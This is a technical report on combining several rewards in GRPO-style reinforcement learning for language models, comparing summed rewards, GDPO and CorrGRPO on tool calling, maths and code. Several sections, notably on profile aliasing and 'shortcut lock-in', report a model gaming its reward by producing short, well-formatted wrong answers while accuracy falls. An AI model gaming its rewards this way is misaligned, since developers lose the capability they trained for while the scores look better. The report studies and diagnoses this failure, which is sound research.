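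Adding rewards also loses information about which ones a response earned. With one reward each for correctness, format and length, a response that is only correct has the profile [1, 0, 0], and one that only has the right format has [0, 1, 0]. At equal weights both total 1, so they receive the same advantage when they are in the same group. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this profile aliasing in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. If every response in the group totals 1, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, even if the profiles differ.

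Liu and colleagues illustrate that last case with three responses that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on another. Normalising the rewards separately would not recover a signal in this example, although they say it would. One reward is exactly 1 minus the other, so at equal weights their normalised advantages cancel.

Aliasing is not necessarily a fault. A developer who sets equal weights has declared a point of format to be worth a point of correctness, which means treating [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0] alike. The exact optimum from the previous section does the same, since it multiplies the probabilities of two responses with equal totals by the same factor. If two rewards check for equally serious faults, aliasing needs no correction. The two responses still affect the model differently, because the update makes the actual text of each more likely and so reinforces the reasoning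 in one and the layout in the other.

This is harmful when the developer would never accept that exchange. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on maths problems with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Equal weights make losing 0.17 points of accuracy to gain 0.70 points of the others a clear improvement, but nobody training a model to do maths wants that. Training can also get stuck there, because correct responses may become too rare to learn from.

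Giving correctness a larger weight solves part of this. With weights of (4, 2, 1), all eight possible profiles have different totals, and any correct response scores higher than any wrong one. The weights therefore fix the ranking within a group, but each reward's share of the update also depends on its spread. If one response in 16 is correct, correctness has a spread of 0.24 and an effective weight of 0.97. A format reward that half the responses earn has an effective weight of 1.0, even though its stated weight is half that of correctness.

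### Dropping the division

The simplest way to preserve the size of the gaps between totals is to skip dividing by the standard deviation, and TRL has an option to do this. Totals of (0, 1) then give advantages of (−0.5, +0.5), and totals of (0, 2) give (−1, +1). Profile aliasing remains, because equal totals still receive equal advantages.

Liu and colleagues tried it on tool calling with Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaging five runs of each method:

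| Training | Live | Non-Live | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.89% | 15.63% | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| Summed-reward GRPO | 50.63% | 37.87% | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| The same without the division | 47.19% | 39.11% | 29.26% | 0% |

Accuracy barely fell, and the correctness reward during training ended higher than with ordinary GRPO, but the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues comment only that removing the division can make training unstable.

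The scales of the two rewards may be part of the explanation, since correctness spans six points and format one. They can't be all of it, because ordinary GRPO used the same scales and reached 76.33%. Removing the division also doesn't change the balance within a group, because it deletes σ_sum from the identity but leaves the ratio between the effective weights unchanged.

The division does change the balance between groups. With it, every group whose totals differ has the same sum of squared advantages. Without it, groups with large gaps between totals dominate. Suppose all four responses in one group tie on correctness and one earns the format reward, while a second group is the one in the table of four responses above. With the division, the two groups count equally, and format alone determines the update in the first. Without it, the sums of squares are 0.75 and 12.75, so the second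 group counts 17 times as much, and in that group the update works against format.

So the mismatch in scale probably does harm because the division is missing. In ordinary GRPO, the division protects the format reward in groups where correctness is tied. This explanation fits both halves of the result, but it is an inference, because Liu and colleagues don't report how often such groups occurred.

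Jiang and colleagues' results offer some support. They trained larger Qwen2.5 models on tool calling with the division in place and both rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1. At equal weights, the 3B model reached 60.48% correct format and the 7B model 76.42%. When they rewarded correctness alone, the figures were 5.61% and 0%. Models evidently don't learn this format just by learning to call tools, and Liu and colleagues' run without the division ended as one would expect of a run with no format reward. Neither team reports the decisive experiment, which would drop the division while keeping both rewards on the same scale.

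Ichihara and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, five times on translation into two target languages. Dr. GRPO's translations did better with the judge in four of the five comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B on Japanese, the judge preferred Dr. GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for ordinary GRPO's.

One likely reason is that both translation scores are continuous and so probably vary in nearly every group, leaving few groups where a weak reward needs protecting. Another is that the scores differ by much less than 1, so without the division the advantages are smaller and the KL penalty restrains the model more. Without the division, Qwen's accuracy and readability scores ended where they started (0.67 and 0.66), whereas ordinary GRPO moved them to 0.65 and 0.74. For Llama on Chinese, the exception among the five,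 the judge's preference was 28.3% without the division and 33.2% with it. In the simulation with 50 actions, Dr. GRPO had the same trouble with the cleaner rewards as ordinary GRPO, as the identity predicts, because dropping the division doesn't change the ratio of the effective weights.

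## Normalising each reward before adding

In summed-reward GRPO, a reward with a large spread has more influence on the update than its weight alone would give it. Normalising each reward within the rollout group before the rewards are added removes this effect of scale. The best-known method that does this is GDPO, which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published in January 2026. It beats summed-reward GRPO in most published comparisons on tool calling, but on other tasks the results range from a clear gain to a collapse.

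### The GDPO algorithm

GDPO computes a separate advantage for every reward with the ordinary GRPO formula. It then multiplies these advantages by the aggregation weights, adds them, and normalises the sums over the whole batch:

$$A_{k,j}=\frac{r_{k,j}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)},\qquad A_j=\sum_k w_k A_{k,j},\qquad \hat A_j=\frac{A_j-\text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\epsilon}$$

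The first mean and standard deviation cover the responses to one prompt, and the second pair covers every response in the batch. Each group's normalised advantages add up to zero, so the batch mean is also zero, and the last step only divides every advantage by the batch standard deviation. This standard deviation grows with the number of rewards. If four uncorrelated rewards all vary in every group and have equal weights, their sum has twice the standard deviation of a single one. Dividing by it stops the updates from growing as a developer adds rewards. Liu and colleagues report that some of their runs failed to converge without this step.

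The two-response example from the previous section has two rewards, each 0 or 1. When the totals are (0, 1), the responses differ on one reward, which contributes advantages of (−0.71, +0.71), and tie on the other, which contributes nothing. When the totals are (0, 2), both rewards contribute (−0.71, +0.71), and the sum is (−1.41, +1.41). Summed-reward GRPO gives ±0.71 in both cases. If a batch held only these two groups, the last step would rescale the advantages to ±0.63 and ±1.26, so the second group's advantages would still be twice as large as the first's.

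GDPO therefore preserves how many rewards favour a response but discards the size of the gap on each one. With two responses, correctness rewards of 3 and −3 normalise to ±0.71, and so do rewards of 3 and 1.5.

In the tool-calling group from the previous section, correctness had a spread of 2 and format a spread of 0.43. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the four responses advantages of +0.42, +0.42, +0.73 and −1.58. Apart from a common factor, the plain sum gave the same advantages with a format weight of 4.6. Dividing a reward by its spread is equivalent to giving it a raw weight of w_k/σ_k. GDPO therefore in effect chooses new raw weights for every group, and each reward's effective weight becomes its stated weight. The result is not obviously better in this group, because the well-formatted response with the wrong tool call gets the highest advantage.

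GDPO also ensures that a reward with a small weight has a small influence in every group. Under the plain sum, group normalisation cancels even a format weight of 0.01 when all the responses in a group tie on correctness. GDPO multiplies that group's advantages by 0.01, and the later normalisation across the batch preserves their size relative to those of other groups.

This works only if the weights multiply the normalised advantages. Multiplying a raw reward by 0.3 also multiplies its standard deviation by 0.3, so the normalisation cancels the weight. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) note in *RVPO* that this happened in their main experiments. Their medical training data gave each marking criterion a weight, such as 1.0 if it was essential and 0.3 if it was optional. They applied these weights to the raw scores, so every criterion counted equally in their GDPO runs.

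Liu and colleagues released implementations of GDPO for the training libraries TRL, verl and NeMo-RL. The TRL code for summed-reward GRPO described in the previous section adds the rewards before normalising, so passing it several reward functions with weights does not produce GDPO.

### Related methods

In 2025, Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed normalising each reward before adding, under the name MO-GRPO. In the previous section's example of two uncorrelated rewards with spreads of 1 and 5, the advantage had correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the rewards. MO-GRPO changes both correlations to 0.71. Multi-reward Normalization, from January 2026, is a parallel form of the idea.

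Separate normalisation does not remove the effect of correlation between rewards. Jiang and colleagues show that for weights adding up to 1, the average squared advantage in a group, before any batch step, is

$$1-2\sum_{k<l}w_kw_l(1-\rho_{kl})$$

where ρ_kl is the correlation between rewards k and l within the group. With two equally weighted rewards, this is 0.9 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.1 at a correlation of −0.8. By this measure, a prompt on which the rewards agree counts nine times as much as one on which they conflict. Under summed-reward GRPO the two prompts would count equally.

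*CorrGRPO* (September 2026) takes another route. It keeps the plain sum's numerator, the distance of a response's total from the group mean, and changes only the denominator:

$$A_j=\frac{\sum_k w_k\big(r_{k,j}-\text{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_l\rho_{kl}}+\epsilon}$$

CorrGRPO replaces the covariances between rewards in GRPO's denominator with correlations, which don't depend on scale. For two rewards, its denominator is about 1.41 if they are uncorrelated and 2 if they always rise and fall together. A reward that does not vary within the group has no effect.

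CorrGRPO doesn't change the numerator, so the balance between rewards within a group stays the same. In the tool-calling group, it gives advantages of +1.90, +1.90, −1.36 and −2.45, which are the plain sum's advantages multiplied by 1.94. But it does change how much each group counts. Measured by squared advantages, this group counts about 20 times as much as one in which only the format of a single response differs. Dropping the division altogether gave a similar ratio of 17, so CorrGRPO may neglect format on tasks like this one for the same reason.

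With the formula as written, the advantages could also become enormous if two rewards with different spreads are perfectly opposed. Their correlations then add up to zero but the numerator does not, so only the tiny constant ε remains in the denominator.

*CorrGRPO* tests the method on code generation with seven rewards, including successful compilation, passing all the tests and running speed. Models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family trained on 2,641 LeetCode problems, and the table shows the average share of problems they solved on four benchmarks:

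| Model size | Untrained | Summed-reward GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

CorrGRPO has the highest average at every size, though the figures have no error bars. At 1.5B it did worse than GRPO on two of the four benchmarks (10.29% against 13.14% on LiveCodeBench, and 57.60% against 58.00% on MBPP). GDPO and the plain sum are nearly equal except at 7B. Since CorrGRPO doesn't rebalance the rewards within a group, its lead must come from how it weights groups against each other. The reward for passing all the tests had by far the largest raw weight in this experiment, so groups whose responses differed on it had large gaps between totals and counted for more.

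### The GDPO paper's results

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with summed-reward GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and code. The tool-calling results are averages over five training runs:

| Model | Method | Live | Non-Live | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Summed-reward GRPO | 50.63% | 37.87% | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 55.36% | 40.58% | 32.81% | 80.66% |
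| Qwen2.5-3B | Summed-reward GRPO | 69.23% | 45.24% | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 71.22% | 46.79% | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO is ahead in every column. Its lead in accuracy is 2.6 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger one, while its lead in format shrinks from 4.3 points to 0.6. The number of steps needed to learn the format varied more from run to run with GDPO than with GRPO.

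The mathematics results, from the set-up with a length limit described earlier, are equal averages of the five benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: GRPO | Accuracy: GDPO | Overlong: untrained | Overlong: GRPO | Overlong: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7% | 51.8% | 55.0% | 63.1% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 54.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
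| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8% | 70.6% | 70.9% | 33.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Nearly all of GDPO's improvement in accuracy over GRPO is in the smallest model, where GDPO was more accurate on every benchmark. For the 7B model, GRPO was slightly more accurate on MATH (94.1% against 93.9%) and OlympiadBench (60.2% against 59.7%). For Qwen3-4B, GRPO was more accurate on AMC (85.2% against 84.3%) and Minerva (52.4% against 51.9%), and the two methods tied on MATH.

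GDPO's largest gains were on AIME, where it led by 6.3, 2.9 and 2.3 points. AIME has only 30 problems, so these leads amount to about one to two problems. All three GDPO models still scored below their untrained versions on AIME, by 0.4 to 6.8 points, because of the length limit. Liu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to every test question, which reduces the noise from testing, but they don't report repeated training runs for mathematics. The evidence that GDPO controls length better is more consistent, since it had fewer overlong responses on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

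The code experiment trained the 7B model for 400 steps on 24,000 programming problems. One reward was the share of test cases passed, one was for programs that ran without compilation or runtime errors, and one was for short responses, which counted only if the program passed every test. Liu and colleagues also ran a version without the reward for error-free programs. These are averages over four benchmarks:

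| Rewards | Method | Tests passed | Overlong | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | None | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| Two | Summed-reward GRPO | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| Two | GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Three | Summed-reward GRPO | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Three | GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, GDPO passes more tests than GRPO, with responses of about the same length. With three, both methods pass the same share of tests, but GDPO has fewer overlong responses and fewer errors. Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's pass rate by 1.4 points and raised GRPO's by 1.0. One possible reason is that, at equal weights, GDPO gives every active reward an equal share of the update, so a third reward cuts the pass rate's share from a half to a third.

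### What other teams found

Three other teams have compared the two methods on the same kind of tool-calling data. The accuracies are comparable only within a team:

| Team | Model size | Summed-reward GRPO | GDPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1.5B | 30.18% | 32.81% | +2.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | 3B | 39.20% | 40.87% | +1.7 |
| Montero and colleagues | 1.5B | 70.4% | 71.9% | +1.5 |
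| Montero and colleagues | 3B | 80.3% | 80.7% | +0.4 |
| He and colleagues | 1.5B | 32.55% | 33.82% | +1.3 |
| He and colleagues | 3B | 36.27% | 35.58% | −0.7 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 3B | 51.02% | 52.73% | +1.7 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 7B | 58.38% | 60.13% | +1.8 |

GDPO scores higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by one or two points. The exception, the 3B model of He and colleagues, is weak evidence against it. They averaged four evaluations, which does not capture the variation between training runs. Montero and colleagues trained every tool-calling model five times and found a standard deviation of about 0.4 points between runs. If He and colleagues' runs varied as much, a gap of 0.7 points between two runs could easily be chance.

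Format results are less consistent. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, GDPO raised the share of correctly formatted responses from 60.48% to 65.88% for the 3B model but lowered it from 76.42% to 68.12% for the 7B model.

The most serious contrary result is on mathematics. Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models (models that have had only pretraining) with rewards for correctness and for staying within 4,000 tokens:

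| Method | 4B: accuracy | 4B: within limit | 8B: accuracy | 8B: within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.78% | 90.41% | 33.31% | 94.28% |
| Summed-reward GRPO | 38.99% | 96.39% | 46.26% | 98.71% |
| Per-reward normalisation, no batch step | 38.75% | 96.23% | 45.42% | 98.84% |
| GDPO | 13.41% | 97.81% | 14.69% | 99.99% |

GDPO left both models far less accurate than they were before training. The 8B model solved none of the AIME 2025 problems. Its responses were almost never too long, so it appears to have learned only to keep them short.

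Normalising the length reward could contribute to such an outcome. Both models kept within the limit more than 90% of the time from the start, so in many groups only one response would have been too long. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct and one of those 8 exceeds the limit. In the plain sum, that response and a short wrong one have the same total, so both get an advantage of −0.88. After separate normalisation, the long correct response gets −2.87 and a short wrong one only −0.74. But the version without the batch step normalises the rewards in the same way and did as well as the plain sum, so the collapse must involve the batch step or something else about how Jiang and colleagues ran GDPO.

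The published settings suggest that a difference in filtering may be the cause. Both teams used groups of 16, the same length limit, the same learning rate and 500 steps. In their mathematics runs, Liu and colleagues discarded groups whose responses all had the same score and drew new prompts to replace them. Jiang and colleagues mention no such filter. Without one, these groups add zeros to the batch and shrink its standard deviation. If scores differed within only a tenth of the groups, normalising across the batch would multiply those groups' advantages by about three.

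A steady multiplier of that kind probably wouldn't ruin a run, because the optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels a constant change in the size of the gradients. A multiplier that jumps from one batch to the next could do more damage, and Jiang and colleagues used batches of 128 prompts, while Liu and colleagues used 512. The starting models also differed, since Liu and colleagues' had already been trained further after pretraining. Jiang and colleagues tested none of these explanations.

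Their tool-calling results also suggest that the batch step is not harmful in general. For the 7B model, per-reward normalisation without the batch step gave 44.25% accuracy, below the untrained model's 47.83%, and adding it raised accuracy to 60.13%. The collapse on maths occurred with the batch step at both model sizes, so a single unlucky run is an unlikely explanation, even though Jiang and colleagues report only one trained model per method and setting.

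Montero and colleagues found a decline of another kind. They trained Qwen2.5 models to answer medical questions, each of which came with its own list of 5 to 17 criteria. A GPT-4o-mini judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and each mark served as a separate reward. They trained each model five times per method for 300 steps and tested it every 50 steps on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical questions with marking criteria. The table gives the average score at each run's best checkpoint and at the end:

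| Model size | Weighted sum: best | Weighted sum: end | GDPO: best | GDPO: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.178 | 0.111 |
| 7B | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.192 | 0.022 |
| 14B | 0.232 | 0.039 | 0.207 | 0.042 |

At 7B, GDPO's score fell to 0.022 by the end of training, but the weighted sum fell almost as far, and the difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs. The late decline therefore doesn't show a fault specific to GDPO. A third baseline, in which the judge gave each response a single overall score, ended at 0.160. At 3B, GDPO kept more of its gains.

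For the two larger models, the weighted sum's best checkpoints scored higher than GDPO's. The comparison is slightly uneven because the weighted sum used the priorities of the criteria, whereas GDPO's normalisation cancelled them. Montero and colleagues also ran GDPO once at 7B with the priorities applied after normalisation. That run finished at 0.213, its best score, while the corresponding single run with the weights cancelled finished at 0.026. One run of each is not conclusive, but the gap is large enough to justify a proper test of where the weights are applied.

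### Noise in a nearly constant reward

Dividing each reward by its own spread also enlarges differences that mean nothing. He and colleagues make this objection with an example of four responses in which fluctuations of ±0.05 in an almost constant reward become advantages of ±1.41. The following case uses the same numbers. Only the first response is correct, and a judge gives all four a style score of about 0.9:

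| Response | Correctness | Style | Advantage, plain sum | Advantage, per-reward normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | +1.73 | +0.32 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.49 | +0.84 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.62 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.62 | −0.58 |

The style scores have a standard deviation of 0.035, and dividing 0.05 by that gives 1.41. If the differences between the judge's scores are random, the wrong second response gets the largest advantage by luck. The batch step rescales all four advantages together and leaves their order unchanged. The constant that implementations add to the denominator doesn't help either, because at 0.0001 it shrinks these style advantages by only about 0.3%.

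The problem mainly affects continuous rewards, such as preference scores, because their spread can be arbitrarily small without being zero. A reward that is either 0 or 1 contributes nothing when it is the same across the group, and otherwise its spread is at least 0.43 in a group of four and 0.24 in a group of 16. The correctness reward for tool calling lies in between, because it changes in steps that get smaller as the reference call gets longer.

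Rewards of 0 or 1 can still be noisy if an unreliable judge assigns them. If the judge mistakenly gives one response in a group of 16 a 0 and the other fifteen a 1, that response gets an advantage of −3.87 for this reward after normalisation. An exact program, such as a length check, doesn't make that kind of error.

The plain sum is also vulnerable to noise. In a second example from He and colleagues, one reward is nearly constant and another has only just begun to differ between responses, with a score of 0.04 for one of them. Fluctuations of ±0.03 in the first reward can then cancel the useful signal in the total. Separate normalisation helps when a reward is very noisy, as in Ichihara and colleagues' simulation with a standard deviation of 10, because it reduces the noisy reward to the same spread as the others.

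Whether the inflated noise outweighs the benefit depends on how soon differences in a continuous reward stop reflecting real differences between responses. In He and colleagues' summarisation experiment, GDPO scored a total of 18.80 out of 20 for quality and conciseness, against 18.20 for GRPO with summed rewards. They report that the model was learning both throughout training, so neither score had become nearly constant.

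## Which behaviour is learned first under fixed weights

Normalising each reward separately gives every reward its stated weight within a group, but a model still learns some rewarded behaviours much sooner than others. One reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs in the sampled responses, so a rare behaviour is learned slowly at first, whatever the weight of its reward.

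### A one-parameter model

Take a yes-or-no behaviour, such as using the right format, that occurs in a share p of responses. Suppose a single parameter θ controls it, and that θ is the log-odds of the behaviour, log(p/(1 − p)). With a weight of w, the average reward is wp. Training moves θ in proportion to the derivative of that average:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=w\,p(1-p),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=w\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

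The second equation has an extra factor of p(1 − p) because a given change in log-odds barely moves a probability that is close to 0 or 1. At p = 1%, the success rate grows about 640 times more slowly than at p = 50%. Integrating gives the time needed to get from a starting rate p₀ to 50%:

$$T=\frac{1}{w}\left[\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

Normalising the advantages speeds up the slow phase. In a large group, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing the advantages by it raises the growth rate of the log-odds from w·p(1 − p) to w·√(p(1 − p)). The time for p to rise from p₀ to 50% is then 2(1 − 2p₀)/(w√(p₀(1 − p₀))).

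Most of this benefit is lost when groups are small. At a success rate of 1%, only about 4% of groups of four contain a success, and the rest provide no training signal for the behaviour. Averaging over all possible groups of four gives a rate close to 1.5·w·p(1 − p).

| Starting rate | No normalisation | Normalised, large groups | Normalised, groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108/w | 19.7/w | 73/w |
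| 10% | 13.3/w | 5.3/w | 9.3/w |
| Ratio | 8.1 | 3.7 | 7.9 |

The last row shows how much extra weight the rarer behaviour needs for both behaviours to reach 50% at the same time. With groups of four, doubling or tripling its weight is not nearly enough, so the starting rate can easily matter more than the weight.

The formula also predicts the shape of the learning curve. Without normalisation, going from 1% to 50% takes 108 time units, and the first 95 of those only get it to 10%, so the curve stays flat for a long time and then rises suddenly. The end is as slow as the start, since going from 50% to 99% takes another 108 units.

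The model simplifies training considerably. Its time units are not training steps, so only the ratios between times are meaningful. It gives each behaviour its own parameter, but in a language model, an update for one reward also changes how often the policy earns the others. The model also assumes the same success rate on every prompt and ignores clipping and the optimiser, which affect how far a single batch can move the policy.

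### Tool calling: correct calls first, format later

He et al. trained a model on tool calling using GRPO, with the rewards summed at equal weights. The correctness reward rose sharply and levelled off around steps 25 to 30. The format reward stayed near zero until that point, then climbed quickly and levelled off much later. Zheng et al. found similar timing in their GRPO runs, where the median format reward reached 0.8 at step 34.

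The one-parameter model predicts a flat start followed by a sudden rise for a rare behaviour. Before training, Zheng and colleagues' 1.5B model produced the required layout in 0.23% of benchmark responses. If the rate is similar on the training prompts, a batch of 2,048 responses contains about five in that layout.

Progress then depends on a few lucky responses, which may be why runs differ so much. With GDPO at equal weights, Wang and colleagues' 3B model learned the format, but their 1.5B model barely did. Before training, Zheng and colleagues' 3B model used the format in about a third of its responses, which would be about 670 per batch.

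The starting rate is only part of the explanation, because the correctness reward has a much larger scale. With GDPO, which removes this difference in scale, the format reward reached 0.8 by step 19 instead of step 34 in the runs of Zheng and colleagues. The correctness reward also gives partial credit, so a slightly better call scores slightly higher, whereas the format reward is zero until the whole layout is right.

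If a low starting rate is the obstacle, a developer can raise it before reinforcement learning begins, by fine-tuning the model on example responses. Qian and colleagues tried this with 400 examples. It did raise the rewards during training, but the resulting models did worse on BFCL than models trained by GRPO alone:

| Model | GRPO alone | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.20% | 40.93% |
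| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.98% | 46.42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.38% | 39.25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.10% | 42.54% |

Qian and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models memorised their examples and so generalised less well. Examples that teach only the layout might harm generalisation less, but the researchers did not test that.

### Mathematics: the length limit first

In mathematics training with a length limit, the model learns to satisfy the secondary reward, length, before it learns correctness. Liu and colleagues report that the 1.5B DeepSeek model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, under both GRPO and GDPO. Its correctness reward dropped during the same period and then recovered, more fully with GDPO.

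Zheng and colleagues saw the same dip on benchmark problems. These are their averages at step 50:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: GRPO | Accuracy: GDPO | Correct and within limit: untrained | Correct and within limit: GRPO | Correct and within limit: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 48.93% | 45.52% | 44.12% | 27.75% | 44.69% | 43.47% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.15% | 62.14% | 60.82% | 51.69% | 60.48% | 59.19% |
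| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 64.66% | 58.26% | 57.45% | 36.32% | 56.74% | 56.48% |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, but the share of answers that were both correct and short enough rose by 7 to 20 points. The drop in accuracy is therefore a loss only for a developer who would have accepted the long answers.

Starting rates don't explain this order. Before training, the 1.5B model of Liu and colleagues was right on 51.7% of benchmark questions and stayed within the limit on 36.9%. Neither behaviour was rare, and the one-parameter model predicts from these rates that correctness would be learned slightly sooner.

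The more likely reason is that a single change, stopping earlier, earns the length reward on almost every problem, whereas different problems need different mathematics. Liu and colleagues call the length reward "easier", and for a language model this seems to be mostly why. Accuracy can also vary widely between problems, which the average success rate doesn't show. If a model solves half the problems 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, its average is 50%, but p(1 − p) is only about 0.02 on each problem, compared with 0.25 for a behaviour that occurs half the time on every problem.

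As the one-parameter model predicts, learning slows once most responses are within the limit. When Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GDPO, 80% of training responses were within the limit by step 20, but reaching 99% took until step 111. DeepSeek-R1-7B took 142 steps to reach 99% with GDPO.

### What changing a fixed weight does

A developer who wants accuracy to come first could simply lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-7B, with the correctness weight fixed at 1. The results are averages over the five benchmarks after training:

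| Length weight | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: overlong | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: overlong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.0% | 54.2% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 68.3% | 0.9% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 67.8% | 1.0% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 0.9% | 68.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 68.8% | 2.1% | 69.3% | 1.6% |

(GDPO's accuracy at weight 1 is 68.9% in the table earlier in this report, because the paper gives two slightly different scores for OlympiadBench.)

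Halving the weight to 0.5 made almost no difference. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased the number of overlong answers, and even then the model kept about 97% of the reduction achieved at full weight. The effect was largest on AIME, the hardest exam, where lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 raised GRPO's overlong share from 2.1% to 4.9% and its accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%. GDPO's overlong share rose from 0.2% to 3.9% and its accuracy from 53.1% to 54.7%.

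Liu and colleagues conclude that weights don't reliably set priorities when one reward is much easier than another. But their sweep compares models at the end of training, and a weight can change the speed of learning without changing the result. If the time to learn the limit is inversely proportional to the weight, the 142 steps that Zheng and colleagues measured at full weight become 189, 284 and 568 at the three lower weights. Only the last is longer than a 500-step run. This estimate is rough, because GDPO's batch step and the optimiser would both partly offset a lower weight, but it fits the pattern in the table. Liu and colleagues don't report training curves for the different weights, so we can't tell from their sweep whether a lower weight would have postponed the drop in accuracy.

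Under summed-reward GRPO, the length weight cancels in any group whose responses tie on correctness, which also weakens its effect. A model that is right on 93.6% of MATH problems before training probably produces many such groups. But this can't be the main reason for the weak effect, because the cancellation doesn't happen in GDPO, whose results were just as insensitive to the weight.

Fixed weights can matter a great deal on other tasks. *AdaReasoner* (2026) describes training a model to solve visual problems with the help of tools, using one reward for tool use and one for accuracy. These are the scores on a benchmark called VSP after 100 steps at different weightings:

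| Tool weight : accuracy weight | Navigation | Verification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 51.83% | 95.00% | 71.45% |
| 1 : 2 | 49.50% | 95.80% | 70.55% |
| 1 : 1 | 64.00% | 96.40% | 78.73% |
| 2 : 1 | 90.33% | 96.80% | 93.27% |

Nearly all the improvement is in navigation, since the model already solved most verification problems. A larger weight on the secondary reward also raised accuracy here, presumably because good tool use helps the model find the right route. In the mathematics task, by contrast, the secondary reward competes with accuracy. The runs lasted only 100 steps, so differences in learning speed could also affect the final scores, although *AdaReasoner* reports monitoring the training curves to check that they had levelled off. The paper gives one result per weighting and no error bars.

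### Shortcut lock-in

Learning the easier rewards first is harmless if the model later learns the harder one. Yuan and colleagues describe a case in which it didn't, which they call shortcut lock-in. This was the maths run described earlier, with three equally weighted rewards, in which accuracy fell to 0.090 by step 40 while the total reward rose. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 problems. The format reward required a reasoning block followed by an answer block. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000, where the software cut the response off.

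By step 40, short, well-formatted wrong answers, with the profile (0, 1, 1), had become the most common kind of response. A response that hits the 3,000-token cutoff earns nothing for length, and it also earns nothing for format or accuracy because it never reaches the answer block. Finishing early is therefore worth two points even if the answer is wrong. Suppose a group of eight contains one correct, short response, three short wrong ones and four that hit the cutoff:

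| Response | Number | Total, equal weights | Advantage, equal weights | Advantage, accuracy weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1 | 3 | +1.50 | +1.85 |
| Wrong, short | 3 | 2 | +0.70 | +0.50 |
| Cut off | 4 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.84 |

The correct response has the largest individual advantage, but with equal weights the three wrong ones have a combined advantage of +2.11. The update therefore reinforces short wrong answers as a group more than it reinforces the correct one. On a problem the model couldn't have finished in time, a short wrong answer doesn't lower accuracy. Accuracy probably falls when the model also starts answering quickly on problems it could have solved with more reasoning.

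Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy is then trapped, because few groups still contain a correct response. But it could still escape, because once nearly every response is short and well formatted, accuracy is the only reward that still varies. Under summed-reward GRPO, accuracy then determines the whole update in any group with at least one correct answer. The final model solved 72.0% of MATH-500 problems, whereas at step 40 it was solving only 9% of its training problems. Either it had partly recovered by the end of training or the training problems were much harder than those in MATH-500.

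Yuan and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a doubled accuracy weight and with two other training methods. The figures are averages over three benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 |
| Summed-reward GRPO, equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 |
| Summed-reward GRPO, accuracy weight doubled | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.54 | 86.20 | 85.83 |
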